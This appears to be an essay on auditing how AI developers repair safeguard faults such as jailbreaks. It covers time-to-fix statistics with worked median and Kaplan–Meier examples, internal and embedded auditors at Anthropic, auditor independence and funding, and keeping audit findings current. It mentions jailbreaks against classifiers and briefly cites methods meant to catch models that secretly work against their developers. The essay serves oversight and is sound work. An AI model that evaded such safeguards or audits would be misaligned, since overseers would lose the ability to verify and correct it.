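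If the company replaced both the classifier and the model, either change could explain why the attack works only on the old version. The auditor can separate the two effects by running the old classifier with the new model. Outsiders can't do this, and neither can the auditor if the company has deleted the old classifier. A company that wants auditors to check its repairs therefore has to keep old versions, as Cisco does when it installs each new filter beside the previous one.

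An auditor who takes the configuration from the live system doesn't depend on a separate copy. This would have been useful for GPT-5.5, where UK AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's final safeguards because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The auditor should also sample deployed changes and look for the decision behind each one. An auditor who starts only from fault reports could miss a threshold that someone quietly loosened without any report.

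### Time to fix

Auditors with access to internal records often summarize their findings as the time to fix, which runs from the confirmed report of a fault to a working repair in the deployed system. It's easy to calculate this time in a way that makes a company look much faster than it is.

Suppose a company confirmed ten reports. It closed six of them in 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 30 days, and four are still open after 60 days. The median for the closed reports is halfway between 4 and 5, or 4.5 days. To find the median for all ten, the auditor puts the four open reports at the end of the list, since each has already been open longer than 30 days. The fifth and sixth values are then 6 and 30, so the median is 18 days, however long the open reports eventually take to close.

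| Measure | Closed cases only | All ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.5 days | 18 days |
| Mean | 8.3 days | At least 29 days |
| Fixed within 7 days | 5 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Fixed within 30 days | 6 of 6 | 6 of 10 |

The median of closed cases also makes a company look better if it leaves old faults unrepaired. The figure would stay at 4.5 days if the company never repaired the four old faults, but would rise to 18 if it repaired them on day 61, even though users would be safer. The median of all ten faults would be 18 days either way. That median is imperfect too, because no repair took close to 18 days, so the auditor should also publish the shares of faults fixed within a week and within a month.

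The age of the open cases matters too. If the four open reports were only three days old, it would be wrong to put them at the end of the list, since the company might fix them tomorrow. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they commonly use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It counts each case only for as long as somebody has observed it. With three-day-old open reports, the calculation goes as follows:

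share still open after 5 days = 9/10 × 8/9 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.4

Each fraction is the share of cases under observation that remained open after a repair on day 2, 3, 4 or 5. The denominator falls from 9 to 4 after day 3 because one case was repaired that day and the four newest reports have no data beyond it. The share still open first falls below half on day 5, so the estimated median is 5 days. This estimate assumes that the new reports are no harder to fix than the old ones.

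Counting fixes alone is even less informative. A company could report "six faults fixed" when all six were trivial and four universal jailbreaks remained open. It could also raise the count by splitting one fault into several reports, or by closing an attacker's account and recording that as a fix.

The count also depends on whether the repairs work. Suppose the auditor reruns the attacks and finds that the repairs made in 2 and 3 days had no effect, and that both faults are still open after 60 days. Only four of the ten faults then have a working repair, and the median for all ten rises from 18 days to more than 60.

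An auditor also needs to check the date from which the company measures its time to fix. If the company takes three weeks to confirm a reported fault and then fixes it in two days, its time to fix is two days if measured from confirmation, but the fault was open to attackers for at least 23. An auditor can report both figures because the internal records include the date the report arrived.

### Auditors inside the company

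Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check a company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers they audit. They are standard in banks and listed companies, but AI developers seldom mention them in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for involving internal audit. The scores are based on documents, so some of those companies may have internal auditors without saying so.

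Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits by what they examine. A model-level audit might test whether a classifier reliably blocks harmful answers. A system-level audit checks whether logging, monitoring and incident response work in deployment, and a governance-level audit checks who makes decisions and with what information. An audit of remediation needs all three, because good board oversight doesn't fix a faulty filter, and an auditor who finds that the company detects every jailbreak still doesn't know how often jailbreaks succeed.

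Auditors employed by the developer know the systems, can follow a repair over several years, and don't have to take working jailbreaks out of the building. But outsiders may not trust them, and an engineer who moves to the audit team could end up reviewing a filter she recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. This seems sensible for safeguards, since the executive can keep track of unfinished repairs between the specialists' visits.

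Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing these areas every three or six months after a serious incident, to confirm that the remedy keeps working over several cycles.

### How much an outside auditor can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent organisations check developers' safety claims using confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company.

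*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the best of current practice and recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. The five-step audit would probably be at about this level. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, so an auditor today might not discover it if a company kept a second list of embarrassing faults.

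Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often receive limited access, limited information and little time. They point out that the European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the better-documented audits with access to internal records. For a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by AI models, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mostly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material it received for a later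 review: a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. These reviews examined Anthropic's arguments about risk and did not follow a sample of safeguard faults to their repairs.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. The evaluators can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead that partnership, and its work includes testing safeguards.

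The first detailed terms for such audits came in October, when METR began work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to reduce the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators'. A Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, says six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

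| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require some redactions | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR told Reuters that its report will describe the scope and limits of its access (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so the terms were apparently negotiated.

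Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two restrictions could affect an audit of repairs. Many jailbreaks first appear in customers' conversations, so METR might have to rely on Anthropic's reconstruction of an attack. If lawyers direct the investigation of a serious fault, part of the analysis may be privileged. The restriction on architecture matters less, because an evaluator can rerun an attack without knowing how the model is built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

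The terms for reviewing weapons risks are weaker. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. If SecureBio found that Anthropic had left a biology jailbreak open for months, Anthropic could block publication of that finding. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

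None of the announced terms specifically requires evaluators to audit repairs, but evaluators could start by checking the company's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims and publish the results. Apollo, which tests AI models, designed the method to address the risk that models secretly work against their developers. The method would also work for checking Anthropic's claim that its June classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. An embedded evaluator could ask for the number of attempts, read the transcripts and test variants of the technique.

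OpenAI had not presented its own plan for embedded evaluators by 19 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In September, it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company might keep this promise by having someone test a new model's abilities, without showing anyone its fault reports. The accord is also voluntary, as the Associated Press reported, so it adds little to what Anthropic had already promised.

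### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason not to upset it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping clients use Claude, so publishing a damaging finding could hurt its own sales. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a security product that Accenture built on Claude and a 2025 partnership that created a group of 30,000 people to be trained on the model.

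More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They said that an evaluator should not belong to a leading AI company, have other significant commercial business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. Anthropic says that paying evaluators directly is a temporary measure, used because the work is urgent, and that long-term funding should come from governments or a shared pool. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the partnership isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators with different interests.

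METR uses its own money and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, so a developer can't easily put financial pressure on it. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has separated its embedded team from its other researchers who work with Anthropic.

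Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, so money is only part of the problem. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose a more agreeable examiner or end the arrangement when a contract expires. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the US board that oversees listed companies' accounting firms.

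AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry of AI auditors instead of accreditation. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency, and people could report misconduct by those on the list. The registry would make it easier to find out who had audited a company and whether anyone had complained about the auditor. It would do less than accreditation, because enrolment doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

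### Secrecy and scarce expertise

Outsiders usually see only a summary or redacted version of an audit, so they have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Brundage and colleagues accept this because many of the details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They suggest that the board and sometimes regulators receive the full audit report. An auditor could still publish the number of serious problems reported, the share successfully fixed, and the median time to fix them.

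Attackers can also target auditors. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Rerunning old jailbreaks on the developer's computers would therefore be safer than rerunning them on the auditor's.

Few people know how to test advanced models, and most of them lack auditing experience. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But much of an audit of repairs is fairly ordinary work, and Gomez and colleagues note that conventional IT and security auditors already have most of the skills needed for system-level audits. These auditors could compare the lists of reports with decisions and deployment logs,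 and bring in a specialist to rerun the jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that audit firms form consortia or hire subcontractors where they lack expertise.

### When an audit goes out of date

Developers release major models about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A company that undergoes the annual audits Illinois will require from 2028 could release three new models between audits. Filters change much faster. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and a company that repaired its filters as often as Sangfor handled new threats in 2026 would make about seven repairs in that time.

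Brundage and colleagues would state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when one of them is no longer met. Auditors would examine governance and other things that change slowly at regular intervals, review major releases and incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring for settings that change often. For example, an auditor could record the content hash of a classifier that blocked 98% of test attacks. When the company deploys a retrained version, the hash changes, and the monitoring system marks the 98% figure as expired until someone repeats the test.

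Some findings remain useful after the safeguards change. If the auditor also found that 28 of 30 sampled repairs from the previous six months had worked, that result would still be evidence of how the company handled faults during that period, despite the new classifier and even if the company later replaced every filter the auditor tested.
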